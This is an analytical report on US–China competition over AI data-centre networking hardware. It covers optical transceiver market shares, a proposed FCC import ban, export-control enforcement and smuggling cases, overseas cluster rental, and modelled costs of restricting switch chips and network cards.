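Few good public market-share figures exist for lenses and housings, the easiest parts to replace. The foreign chips and lasers are better documented. In The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, Counterpoint Research analyst Neil Shah notes that Chinese modules contain chips from Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Mitsubishi Electric.

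### How much of the market Chinese companies hold

Innolight, based in Suzhou, is the largest module maker, with 27% of the world market according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026). Eoptolink, based in Chengdu, is its main Chinese rival. Research firms measure the Chinese share in different ways:

| What is measured | Share | Research firm |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments of all modules, 2025 | About two-thirds for Chinese companies | Counterpoint |
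| Revenue from modules for data communication, 2025 | About 60% for Chinese companies | Counterpoint |
| Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | About 56% for Chinese companies | TrendForce |
| Modules of 800G and above | More than 60% for Innolight and Eoptolink alone | LightCounting |

The Korean news site iNews24 reported the Counterpoint figures, I-Connect007 reported TrendForce's, and The Next Web reported LightCounting's. The 800G figure covers only two companies, so the share held by all Chinese makers must be higher. AI clusters mostly buy these fast modules, so Chinese suppliers' share of the whole market understates how much the clusters rely on them.

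TrendForce also estimates that Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, which mainly serve North American customers, have about 46% of world capacity. That is roughly four-fifths of Chinese makers' total capacity. Chinese operators have little reason to fear a shortage of assembly lines, because their suppliers already build far more modules for export than for the home market.

American customers matter just as much to the module makers. Innolight earned 61.7% of its revenue in the US in the first quarter of 2026, or about 12 billion yuan, according to The Next Web. Eoptolink gets 96% of its revenue from exports, though not all of that comes from the US.

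### Can Chinese companies replace the foreign parts?

Chinese companies still make few of the most advanced optical components they need, according to iNews24, which gives no figures. Progress varies by part.

Continuous lasers are the most promising type for Chinese suppliers. Yuanjie, in Shaanxi province, sells them for silicon photonics modules. These lasers only have to produce a strong, steady beam, because the silicon chip does the fast switching. EMLs are harder to make because the laser chip has to do this switching, at 200 Gb/s per lane in 1.6 Tb/s modules. Several Chinese companies make slower EMLs or have developed 100 Gb/s versions, but American and Japanese suppliers lead at 200 Gb/s. A Chinese module maker that lost access to foreign EMLs could move more of its production to silicon photonics.

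The DSP is a bigger obstacle. Like a switch chip, it needs very fast SerDes, but it must also run on a few watts. The first DSPs for 800 Gb/s modules used a 7 nm process, and the newest ones for 1.6 Tb/s use 3 nm. There is little public evidence of a Chinese DSP in volume production for 800 Gb/s modules. The November 2026 foundry restrictions make one harder to produce at TSMC. SMIC could probably make an 800 Gb/s DSP instead, at a higher cost.

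Engineers can also leave the DSP out. In linear pluggable optics, the switch chip's SerDes drive the modulator directly, which saves power but leaves less margin for error. The method works best when one company controls the equipment at both ends, as Huawei does. The 6,912 modules in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 appear to use it. H3C and Ruijie could use linear optics with Broadcom switch chips, but they would still rely on those chips to clean up the signal.

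American companies can still sell these parts to most Chinese module makers. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Innolight on its list of Chinese military companies, under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The listing restricts government contractors' purchases from Innolight but does not stop Broadcom or Lumentum from selling to it.

### The proposed US import ban

On 4 August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was working on a ban on importing new models of Chinese optical modules, which American officials call optical transceivers. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the next day. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cites three industry officials who gave a similar account of the ban.

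#### The legal route

Most electronic devices that emit radio-frequency energy need the FCC's authorisation before a company can import or sell them in the US. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get this authorisation. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that the FCC can add equipment to the list only after national security agencies determine that it poses an unacceptable risk.

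The list originally named companies such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-made products to it, first drones and then consumer routers, power inverters and robots. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as fast, flexible and hard to undo in court.

In those categories, the ban depends on where a product is made. If the FCC treats optical modules the same way, Arnold & Porter expect the ban to cover any foreign-made module, including one that an American company designs and assembles abroad. A company could apply for conditional approval to keep importing while it moves production to the US. For robots and inverters, applicants must submit a detailed plan for the move and disclose their whole supply chain.

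#### The security rationale

The administration fears that Beijing could use the modules to steal data, install malware or disrupt American data centres. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* notes that stealing data through a module is not easy. Two equipment vendors told the outlet they suspected the ban's real aim was to stop relying on China for a critical part.

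Sabotage is a more plausible security risk than data theft. An optical module contains a small controller with its own software, and a hostile maker could design the module to fail on command. To steal data, the module would have to pick out something useful from hundreds of gigabits per second and send it out of the building, but modules normally have no outside connection of their own. Neither the FCC nor the White House has published evidence that a Chinese module has done either.

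#### What the ban might cover

The FCC has not published a text, and the effect would depend on several definitions that remain open:

- The ban could apply to Chinese companies wherever they manufacture, to anything made in China, or to all foreign-made modules. Innolight and Eoptolink both have factories in Thailand, which only a rule based on Chinese production would leave alone.
- It could cover finished modules or also the parts inside them. One vendor told Fierce Network that including lasers would have a very different effect, because most of them come through China.
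- It could extend to switches with built-in optics. TrendForce raises this possibility for optical units mounted beside the switch chip or in the same package.
- A "new model" could mean a faster generation or any product with a changed part.

In July the FCC moved to refuse authorisation to products containing "logic-bearing hardware components" from companies on the Covered List, and gave optical transceivers as an example, according to Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be 'terrible,' analysts say*. The final version in September left transceivers out, Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. That decision did not end work on the separate import ban.

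#### Industry objections

Some data centres need millions of modules. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, warned that a ban could nearly halt construction and leave accelerators that cloud companies have already bought sitting unused. Microsoft and other companies took their concerns to White House officials, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

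Counterpoint estimates that the American makers Coherent and Lumentum could not replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. The American companies lack the clean rooms, automated packaging lines and high-yield production to do so. The vendors who spoke to Fierce Network thought that building an American factory would take two to three years even if rushed, and that moving the whole supply chain would take five to ten years. One said customers expected to pay 5% to 7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expected a premium closer to 25%.

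These companies have an interest in keeping access to cheap modules, and their gloomiest forecasts assume a broad ban. If already authorised models remained legal, as under the FCC's rules on robots, operators could keep buying today's 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s modules, and the ban would take effect gradually as data centres moved to faster ones.

#### Where the proposal stands

In November the administration was considering a narrower version. Two of the people who spoke to Reuters said officials might bar only modules that carry 3.2 Tb/s, twice the speed of the fastest ones now in wide use. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, which described the idea in October, expects makers to increase production of 3.2 Tb/s modules in 2028 and operators to install them widely in 2029. That schedule would give American suppliers about two years to expand.

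As of 11 November the FCC was still working on the ban and had not discussed it publicly, according to AsiaOne. The House Select Committee on China wants the agency to go ahead. In September, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill that would keep Chinese modules out of sensitive federal systems, a much smaller market than commercial data centres.

### How Beijing could retaliate

The Chinese embassy in Washington has promised "necessary measures" against any action that materially harms China's interests. On 5 August, the day after the Reuters report, China's commerce ministry tightened controls on drone exports to the US and added six American entities to a countermeasures list. It also barred Compliance Testing LLC from doing business in China because the company had worked with the FCC. Beijing presented these steps as a response to earlier American restrictions, including the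 ban on foreign drones, so they don't show how it would react to a ban on optical modules.

Beijing could stop exports of the modules themselves. That would hurt American data centres quickly, but it would also cost Innolight most of its revenue and give Coherent and Lumentum a reason to expand.

Indium phosphide would be a more selective target. Laser makers grow their devices on wafers of it, and China has required licences to export the material since February 2025. TrendForce warns that tighter limits on these wafers could worsen the shortage of modules. The US would keep some of its supply because Japanese companies such as Sumitomo Electric also make the wafers, but the American supplier AXT manufactures its wafers in China. The limits could also hurt Chinese companies such as Innolight, which would get fewer lasers if Lumentum or Mitsubishi Electric ran short of wafers.

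### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The 23 in AI concern models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists chip design among the subjects covered.

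The cluster category could include methods for connecting accelerators, depending on the technical definitions in the draft's annex, but the main notice does not mention network equipment or optics. Even if the final catalogue includes some network technology, it should not stop sales of finished equipment. A ministry spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies fall outside the controls, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Innolight could therefore keep shipping modules to American customers.

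The controls apply when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign ownership. They could affect a Chinese company that licensed a listed cluster design to a foreign manufacturer. Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the ministry since 16 October, although the final catalogue is still pending.

The draft also makes exceptions that would suit Huawei. It exempts technology that is already public, which should include the UnifiedBus specification Huawei has published. The state news agency Xinhua reports that Chinese companies would get automatic licences to use technology in their own computing centres abroad, have chips made by foreign foundries and take part in international standards work.

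## Does controlled network equipment still reach China?

Most of the foreign network equipment in Chinese AI clusters probably arrived legally, since American companies can sell ordinary cards and switches to most Chinese buyers without a licence. Prosecutors and researchers have documented many illegal sales of accelerators and the servers that contain them, but they rarely mention network equipment. The one switch that researchers found in a Chinese contract may not have needed a licence. Chinese companies can also rent complete clusters abroad to use accelerators and a network without importing either.

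### Lawful sales and breaches

When ByteDance buys network cards or Broadcom-based switches, the sale is normally lawful. An unlicensed sale of American network equipment would break US rules in three main situations:

- The buyer is on the Entity List.
- The seller knows that a covered part will go into a Chinese supercomputer above the US size threshold.
- The equipment is built into a server or rack with controlled accelerators.

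An InfiniBand switch might also need a licence because of its own classification, which is unsettled.

The first situation is less clear when a listed company has subsidiaries. The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026) describes how Aivres, the renamed American subsidiary of the listed server maker Inspur, kept buying Nvidia servers and exporting them through Southeast Asia. Asia Times calls this a loophole in the Entity List. Aivres could lawfully buy the servers because the list did not name it, but sending them on to China without a licence would still breach the controls. The same gap would let such a subsidiary buy switches and network cards.

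### What Chinese purchase records show

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, published a study in September of how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records, and described three routes:

1. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts.
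2. Traders sent 50 shipments of restricted accelerators, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
3. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China, which does not prove that the hardware went there.

The study's summary does not mention switches, network cards or NVLink parts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named and believes the true total is much higher. The count would also miss a network card inside a server unless the contract listed it separately. Purchases this small need little network equipment anyway. With one network card per accelerator, a single 64-port switch could connect all 56.

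C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a July fact sheet based on contracts from the same months, identifies one switch model, Nvidia's Quantum-2 QM9700. Peking University Health Science Centre awarded a contract for a hospital AI platform that includes this InfiniBand switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server. The record lists all of this as "1 lot", so it does not show how many switches the centre ordered.

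C4ADS notes that such hardware is subject to US export controls. The EAR do apply to almost every American product, but many need no licence. Whether this switch needed one depends on its classification, the buyer and the intended use. C4ADS reports that Peking University has indirect ties to China's defence industry, but does not say that it is on the Entity List. A contract also doesn't show when the switch entered China, or whether the supplier already had it in stock. The award is good evidence that Chinese institutions can order Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, but weak evidence that this one was exported illegally.

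Two studies by WireScreen, a company that maps Chinese corporate ownership, cover more buyers. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines purchases by the military and government. *Deep Learning* (2026) covers Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| Study | Records examined | Accelerators named | Network equipment named in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
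| C4ADS, fact sheet | Contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips | One InfiniBand switch model |
| Costello | More than 3,800 | A100, H100, A800, H800 | None |
| WireScreen | 54, over seven months | A100, H100, RTX 5090 | None |

All three studies searched for accelerators, so they could easily have missed network equipment. Costello found that American accelerators often appeared in the records disguised as part of supposedly domestic Chinese servers, and a network card would be even easier to overlook.

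Some of the buyers are on the Entity List. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a listed university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026. An American company would have needed a licence to sell that university even a basic network card. The report names only accelerators, so it is not evidence that the university bought network equipment with them.

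### What prosecutors have alleged

Criminal cases also focus on accelerators, some of them sold on their own. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida case in which the defendants allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. Investigators stopped the export of 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

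The largest cases involve whole servers. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply Chinese customers. At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Fortune (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro, which is not a defendant. Its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw is one of the three people charged and has pleaded not guilty.

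Later cases follow the same pattern. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a smuggling case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company in October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million.

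None of these announcements lists a switch, a network card or an NVLink part. Some network equipment almost certainly travelled inside the servers, because Nvidia's standard eight-accelerator design includes NVLink switch chips. But the announcements do not give enough detail to estimate how much. Some servers use plug-in accelerator cards without NVLink switches, and customers often choose their network cards separately.

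A closer legal parallel is the case against Cadence, which pleaded guilty over exports of chip-design technology to a Chinese university that builds supercomputers. The university was on the Entity List, so the buyer mattered more than the product's technical performance. Prosecutors could use the same approach against a supplier that knowingly sold ordinary switches to a listed organisation.

### Why there is little reason to smuggle switches

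Accelerators are worth smuggling because Chinese buyers cannot easily get them any other way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Smuggled accelerators could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A dealer would struggle to charge such a premium for a network card that most Chinese companies can order legally.

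Legally available network equipment also makes smuggled accelerators more useful. An operator that obtains a few hundred smuggled servers still has to connect them, and can usually buy the switches, optical modules and cables for the scale-out network through normal channels.

Epoch AI started from known or alleged cases involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for exaggerated claims and undetected smuggling. It made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales. Nobody has comparable figures for network equipment, so these methods would not produce a meaningful estimate for it.

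### Why network equipment is harder to police

Investigators have an obvious place to start because Nvidia dominates the accelerator market. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a buyer who used a Thai company's name to order 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips. The deal fell through after the chip's maker could not verify the supposed customer in Thailand.

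Ethernet equipment passes through more companies than InfiniBand or NVLink equipment does. A chip from Broadcom or Marvell may go to a distributor, then a switch maker, a reseller and finally an operator, and each company may know only its immediate customer. InfiniBand and NVLink would be easier to control because Nvidia supplies almost all of both, though it also sells InfiniBand equipment through distributors.

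The intended use of network equipment is also harder to recognise than that of AI chips. Suppose a data-centre company orders 1,000 network cards of 400 Gb/s each. The cards could equip 125 AI servers at eight per server, or 500 machines for storage or video at two per server. The supplier cannot tell from the order alone which the customer plans to build, whereas a large order of H200s is plainly for AI or scientific computing.

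Second-hand sales make the controls harder to enforce. When operators upgrade to faster networks, they can sell the old cards and switches to dealers, who may split them among many buyers. The EAR still apply to American equipment after its first sale, but the manufacturer may not know it has been resold. Enforcement is difficult even for accelerators. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and cites reports that found dozens of dealers.

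Some accelerators are checked after delivery. Nvidia staff inspected one installation because the order was so large, according to Epoch AI, and the Commerce Department inspects some foreign data centres. But the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Suppliers have little reason to make similar visits for a network card that didn't need a licence.

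New tracking requirements might do little to keep controlled network equipment out of China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a Senate proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Extending this to network equipment would mean tracking far more products, most of them in data centres with no connection to a breach of the controls.

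### Renting accelerators and the network together

A Chinese company that rents a cluster abroad gets a working network without importing any equipment. The foreign operator buys the network cards, switches and optical modules and connects them to the accelerators. The Chinese company sends data and software over the internet and receives the results.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes one such arrangement. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access through an Indonesian company to 32 Nvidia GB200 racks in Jakarta, each with 72 accelerators, for a total of 2,304. This also let INF Tech use Nvidia's NVLink network, which it could not have imported inside those racks without a US licence.

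The arrangement appears to have been legal at the time, but a similar one would now need a licence because it would be roughly seven times the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Before the rule, renting computing time was an attractive alternative to smuggling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access a "path of least resistance" for organisations trying to avoid controls on shipments. The House Select Committee on the CCP also concluded that China was getting around chip controls through the cloud. Costello found that the Chinese military, too, increasingly turned to companies that sell computing time.

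#### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The total is uncertain, because companies rarely disclose these contracts. Megaspeed, which serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, gives some idea of the possible scale. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators by November 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000 of them, leaving around 50,000 unexplained. There is no public breakdown of who used the 86,000, so they cannot all be counted as Chinese rental.

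Estimates of China's computing power also differ in whether they count overseas rental. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes accelerators that Chinese companies can use abroad as well as those inside China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes overseas rental.

Some foreign cloud companies may depend heavily on Chinese customers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider could meet that condition and still earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers.

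Chinese companies have also owned equipment abroad through subsidiaries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that sales to these subsidiaries needed a licence, but it let them keep using equipment they had already bought, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, argues that the department's unclear rules had allowed these sales for more than a year.

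#### How a listing affects a rental company

Washington can also restrict the foreign company that owns a cluster. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The listing also covers six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips but did not say they had done so.

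Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse. The licence requirement covers ordinary network cards and Ethernet switches, which the remote-access rule does not. Megaspeed can keep running its existing accelerators, but it will struggle to replace a broken American switch or expand the network around them.

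## Would a US control on network equipment slow Chinese AI?

Halting American sales of the fastest switch chips and network cards would probably delay many new Chinese clusters by a few months and raise their cost by a few per cent. It would have little effect on clusters that already work, or on those Huawei equips with its own parts. A wider ban could do more damage, but it would also harm banks, telecoms operators and other ordinary customers. Few people have publicly proposed either measure.

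### Who has proposed a control

Published proposals to restrict switches, network cards, switch chips or SerDes designs are rare. In one of the closest, from October 2024, the two leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked the Commerce Department to consider adding silicon photonics to the control list. They worried mainly that computing with light could let China get around the limits on conventional chips. As a restriction on AI networks, the control would target a field in which China is already strong.

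The Trump administration nearly issued a broader rule in early 2026. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes it as covering accelerators and networking hardware. Under the draft that Reuters saw, summarised by TrendForce, buyers could get an exemption by running software that stopped their chips from being linked into large clusters. The administration withdrew the plan before issuing it, according to Fudan University. The software would have limited American accelerators, so it would not have affected a cluster of Huawei Ascends.

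Researchers who study international AI agreements have similar ideas. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building chips into fixed groups with very little bandwidth to the outside, or capping how many chips an owner may connect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for such agreements. Its list of hardware restrictions includes AI chips and chipmaking equipment but has no entry for network equipment. Only one of the eight would control exports of non-AI chips, which could include switch chips.

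Most supporters of tighter controls want to start with something other than network equipment. In FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), the China analyst Craig Singleton counts interconnects among America's "strategic assets", but the group's priorities for Congress include no measure on network equipment. None of the six bills that Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, recommended to the Senate Banking Committee includes one either. McGuire (2025) told a House committee that the best targets are chipmaking machines and their components, because controls on AI chips work only while China can't make its own.

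### Four possible forms

Washington could restrict network equipment by its speed, its use, its buyer or the way Chinese companies design and manufacture it.

| Form | Does China depend on the item? | How soon could it replace it? | Can Washington police it? | Cost to the US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed threshold | Yes, outside Huawei | Months with slower parts; longer at equal speed | Fairly well at the first sale, poorly after resale | High, because it affects ordinary customers |
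| End-use rule for large clusters | Yes, outside Huawei | As above | Poorly | Low |
| Ban on named buyers | Yes, for H3C and Ruijie | Months, if other switch makers can still buy | Well for direct sales, poorly for resales | Moderate |
| Limits on design and manufacture | Yes, for most Chinese designers | Probably years for the fastest chips | Best, because there are few suppliers | Low in lost sales |

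#### A speed threshold

BIS could require a licence for every switch chip or network card above a certain speed. It tried a similar limit on accelerators in 2022, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower interconnects. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for treating interconnect speed as a key chokepoint. Manufacturers could understate a chip's speed or sell chips whose speed the customer could change later.

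A threshold on a switch chip's total capacity would be harder to evade that way, but buyers could still use several slower chips. The right level is also hard to choose. John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, has proposed selling China only accelerators that are at most slightly better than those it can make in quantity. The same principle would put the limit for switch chips just above 25.6T if BIS judged China's capability by Centec, which sells to other switch makers. If BIS counted Huawei's own switches, the limit would be at least 51.2T, and most of today's sales could continue.

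#### An end-use rule

The supercomputer rule already restricts some parts for large Chinese clusters. BIS could extend it to all switches and network cards and replace its definition of a supercomputer with one based on AI computing power, such as the limit of 12,000,000 TPP in the remote-access rule. An Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,480 (780 × 16), so 962 of them would exceed that limit.

Such a rule would not affect most ordinary trade, but suppliers would struggle to apply it. A cluster of 962 accelerators needs only about 24 switches with 51.2T chips, and a switch maker could take that many chips from an order of thousands. Enforcement is uncertain even for accelerators. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) calculated that roughly 4,550 of Nvidia's H20s meet the existing definition of a supercomputer. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* argues that Tencent had very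 likely breached the existing supercomputer rule by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model.

#### A ban on named buyers

BIS could put H3C's switch business and Ruijie on the Entity List, which would stop them from buying American parts for any product. H3C sells millions of small devices to offices and schools, so much of the effect would fall on products unrelated to AI. Alibaba and Tencent design their own switches and could keep buying chips unless BIS listed them too.

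The list needs constant updating because buyers can order through new companies. Feith said in June 2026 that that year's additions were on track to be the fewest in a decade.

#### Limits on design and manufacture

This form is the closest to existing policy. In its 2026 report on China's AI supply chain, the House Select Committee on the CCP asked Congress to have BIS close the foundry rule's exceptions for chips with fewer transistors. The committee was thinking of AI processors, but when BIS closed those exceptions for Chinese designers in November, it also restricted many network chips.

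BIS could go further by requiring a licence to supply SerDes designs, or the software for designing them, to any Chinese company that makes fast network chips. It would have to supervise only a few licensors and foundries. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* similarly argues that chipmaking machines are easier to control than finished chips, because the machines are heavy and hard to install while the chips are easy to hide. But such limits take years to have their full effect, and they do not stop a Chinese operator from buying Broadcom's chips.

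### A halt to sales of 51.2T chips and 400G cards

Suppose that Washington suddenly stopped all sales to China of switch chips of 51.2T or more and network cards of 400 Gb/s or more, including finished equipment that contains them. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- American companies can still sell China slower parts, including 25.6T switch chips and 200 Gb/s cards.
- Each operator wants to connect 8,192 accelerators at 400 Gb/s each, with enough switches for all of them to send at full speed.
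- An accelerator and its share of the server cost $30,000, or $246 million for the cluster.
- A 51.2T switch costs $50,000 before the halt. A 25.6T switch costs $45,000 afterwards, half as much again as its normal $30,000, because demand rises.
- Switch makers and operators have three months of parts in stock, about as much as Ruijie appears to hold.
- Redesigning the network, getting the new parts and testing them takes six months.

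The prices are round figures chosen to show the likely scale. The delay is the changeover time minus the time the stock lasts, so here it is three months. A company with six months of stock would have no delay, and one with no stock would have a delay of six months.

#### A state data centre with Broadcom chips

The first operator is a state-owned company with domestic accelerators and domestic 400 Gb/s cards. It had planned to buy 192 H3C switches with Broadcom's 51.2T chips for $9.6 million.

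After the halt, the operator could use 25.6T chips and divide the network into eight parallel planes. This would require 384 switches, at a cost of $17.3 million. The extra $7.7 million is about 3% of what the operator spends on accelerators and servers.

A conventional three-tier network would need 640 switches and 16,384 more optical modules. At $500 per module, the extra cost would be about $27 million, or 11%. Operators therefore have a good reason to use planes, despite the more complicated cabling.

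The delay could cost the operator more than the switches do. If the accelerators have already arrived and have a four-year useful life, leaving them idle for three months wastes a sixteenth of that life, worth about $15 million. The operator could avoid part of the delay by buying Huawei's 51.2T switches, if Huawei had enough to sell.

Beijing's survey of Broadcom equipment may already have prompted some state operators to plan for such a change.

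#### A private operator with Nvidia accelerators

The second operator is a private company with 1,024 Nvidia servers of eight accelerators each. If the servers are already connected, the halt affects only spare parts. If 2% of the network cards and switches fail each year, the company would need about 164 cards and four switches annually. It could probably take these from stock, buy them second-hand or remove them from less important machines.

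A new cluster is harder to equip. If the company has its own 400 Gb/s card, as Alibaba does, it faces the same extra cost for switches as the state data centre. Otherwise it could install one 200 Gb/s card for each accelerator, which would halve the bandwidth. Two cards per accelerator would restore it, but a server with eight accelerators would then need sixteen cards, and many servers lack the slots.

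With slower network cards, the cluster would need no more switches than in the original plan. A 25.6 Tb/s switch chip can serve 128 ports of 200 Gb/s, so 192 switches can connect all 8,192 accelerators in two tiers. The operator would save a little money, but each accelerator would have half the bandwidth.

The size of the slowdown depends on the job. If accelerators spend 10% of each training step waiting for the network, and halving the bandwidth doubles that wait, each step takes 10% longer. The cluster then does the work of about 7,450 accelerators at the old speed, a loss worth $22 million of hardware. Some jobs would lose almost nothing, while others would lose more because communication that used to overlap with computation would begin to delay it.

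#### A Huawei cluster

The third operator buys 8,192 Ascends in Huawei supernodes, which use Huawei's own switches and network ports, so the halt would add no direct cost or delay. But it might reduce the supply of Ascends if other companies turned to Huawei for switches. Based on the earlier comparison of Nvidia's chips, 384 switch chips contain about as many transistors as 400 accelerators, so equipping another company's cluster could take some advanced manufacturing capacity away from Ascend production.

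| Cluster of 8,192 accelerators | Extra switches | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State data centre, 25.6T chips in planes | 192 | $7.7 million for switches | About 3 months |
| Private operator, new cluster with 200 Gb/s cards | None | About 10% longer per step in the example | About 3 months |
| Private operator, existing cluster | None | Spare parts | None |
| Huawei cluster | None | None directly | None |

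The effect of a US control on network equipment therefore depends heavily on Huawei's market share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese accelerator designer, are set to dominate China's AI server market. The control would not reach customers that move from Nvidia to Huawei's complete systems, but customers that choose Cambricon may still need Broadcom-based switches.

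#### Larger clusters and a wider halt

The penalty grows when a cluster is too large for two tiers of 25.6T switches. Global Times' *Can China’s chips power its AI boom?* (2026) describes a China Telecom tender for an estimated 5,248 AI servers. If each server had eight accelerators and eight 400 Gb/s ports, the cluster would have 41,984 ports. Connecting them all at full speed in eight planes would take 984 switches with 51.2T chips. With 25.6T chips, it would take 3,280, because each plane would need a third tier.

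China Telecom could avoid the third tier by building three separate clusters, which would need about 1,970 switches in total. The tender may cover several sites anyway, and supernodes would change the calculation. The example still shows that a control would have the most effect on a single training job that needs tens of thousands of accelerators.

A wider halt would also stop sales of American 25.6T chips. Operators outside Huawei would then depend mainly on Centec, and switching might take a year instead of six months. Three months of stock would reduce the delay to nine months. For every 100,000 accelerators, two-tier networks would need about 4,700 of Centec's chips. At an assumed $5,000 each, these would cost about 170 million yuan, or 15% of Centec's 2025 revenue. Centec could probably finance that much growth, but whether it could get the chips made is less clear because it has not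 disclosed its manufacturing process.

### Inference and training with less communication

Inference, or running a finished model, usually puts less strain on the network between groups of accelerators than training does. FDD Action's briefers estimated that a model with 14 to 80 billion parameters is good enough for 70% to 80% of a typical office worker's tasks. At one byte per parameter, even the largest of these needs only 80 GB of memory, so a single eight-accelerator server can run it without a scale-out network.

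Very large models don't necessarily need one either. The same briefing estimates that one copy of Anthropic's Mythos, a leading American model, occupies 25 to 50 of Nvidia's B200s. A copy of that size would fit inside one supernode. Faster switches between supernodes would still help a service move users' requests and stored results, but the service would work without them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this difference to propose a limit on training that leaves most inference alone. Special equipment would restrict the connection between groups of chips to, for example, 1 Mb/s, and inspectors could physically check this restriction. Exchanging the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model over one such link would take about 26 days, compared with 5.6 seconds at 400 Gb/s. The same link could still carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second,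 at four bytes per token.

An export control would be far weaker than that. China would not have to admit inspectors, and operators could restore the missing bandwidth by adding switches or running slower cards in parallel.

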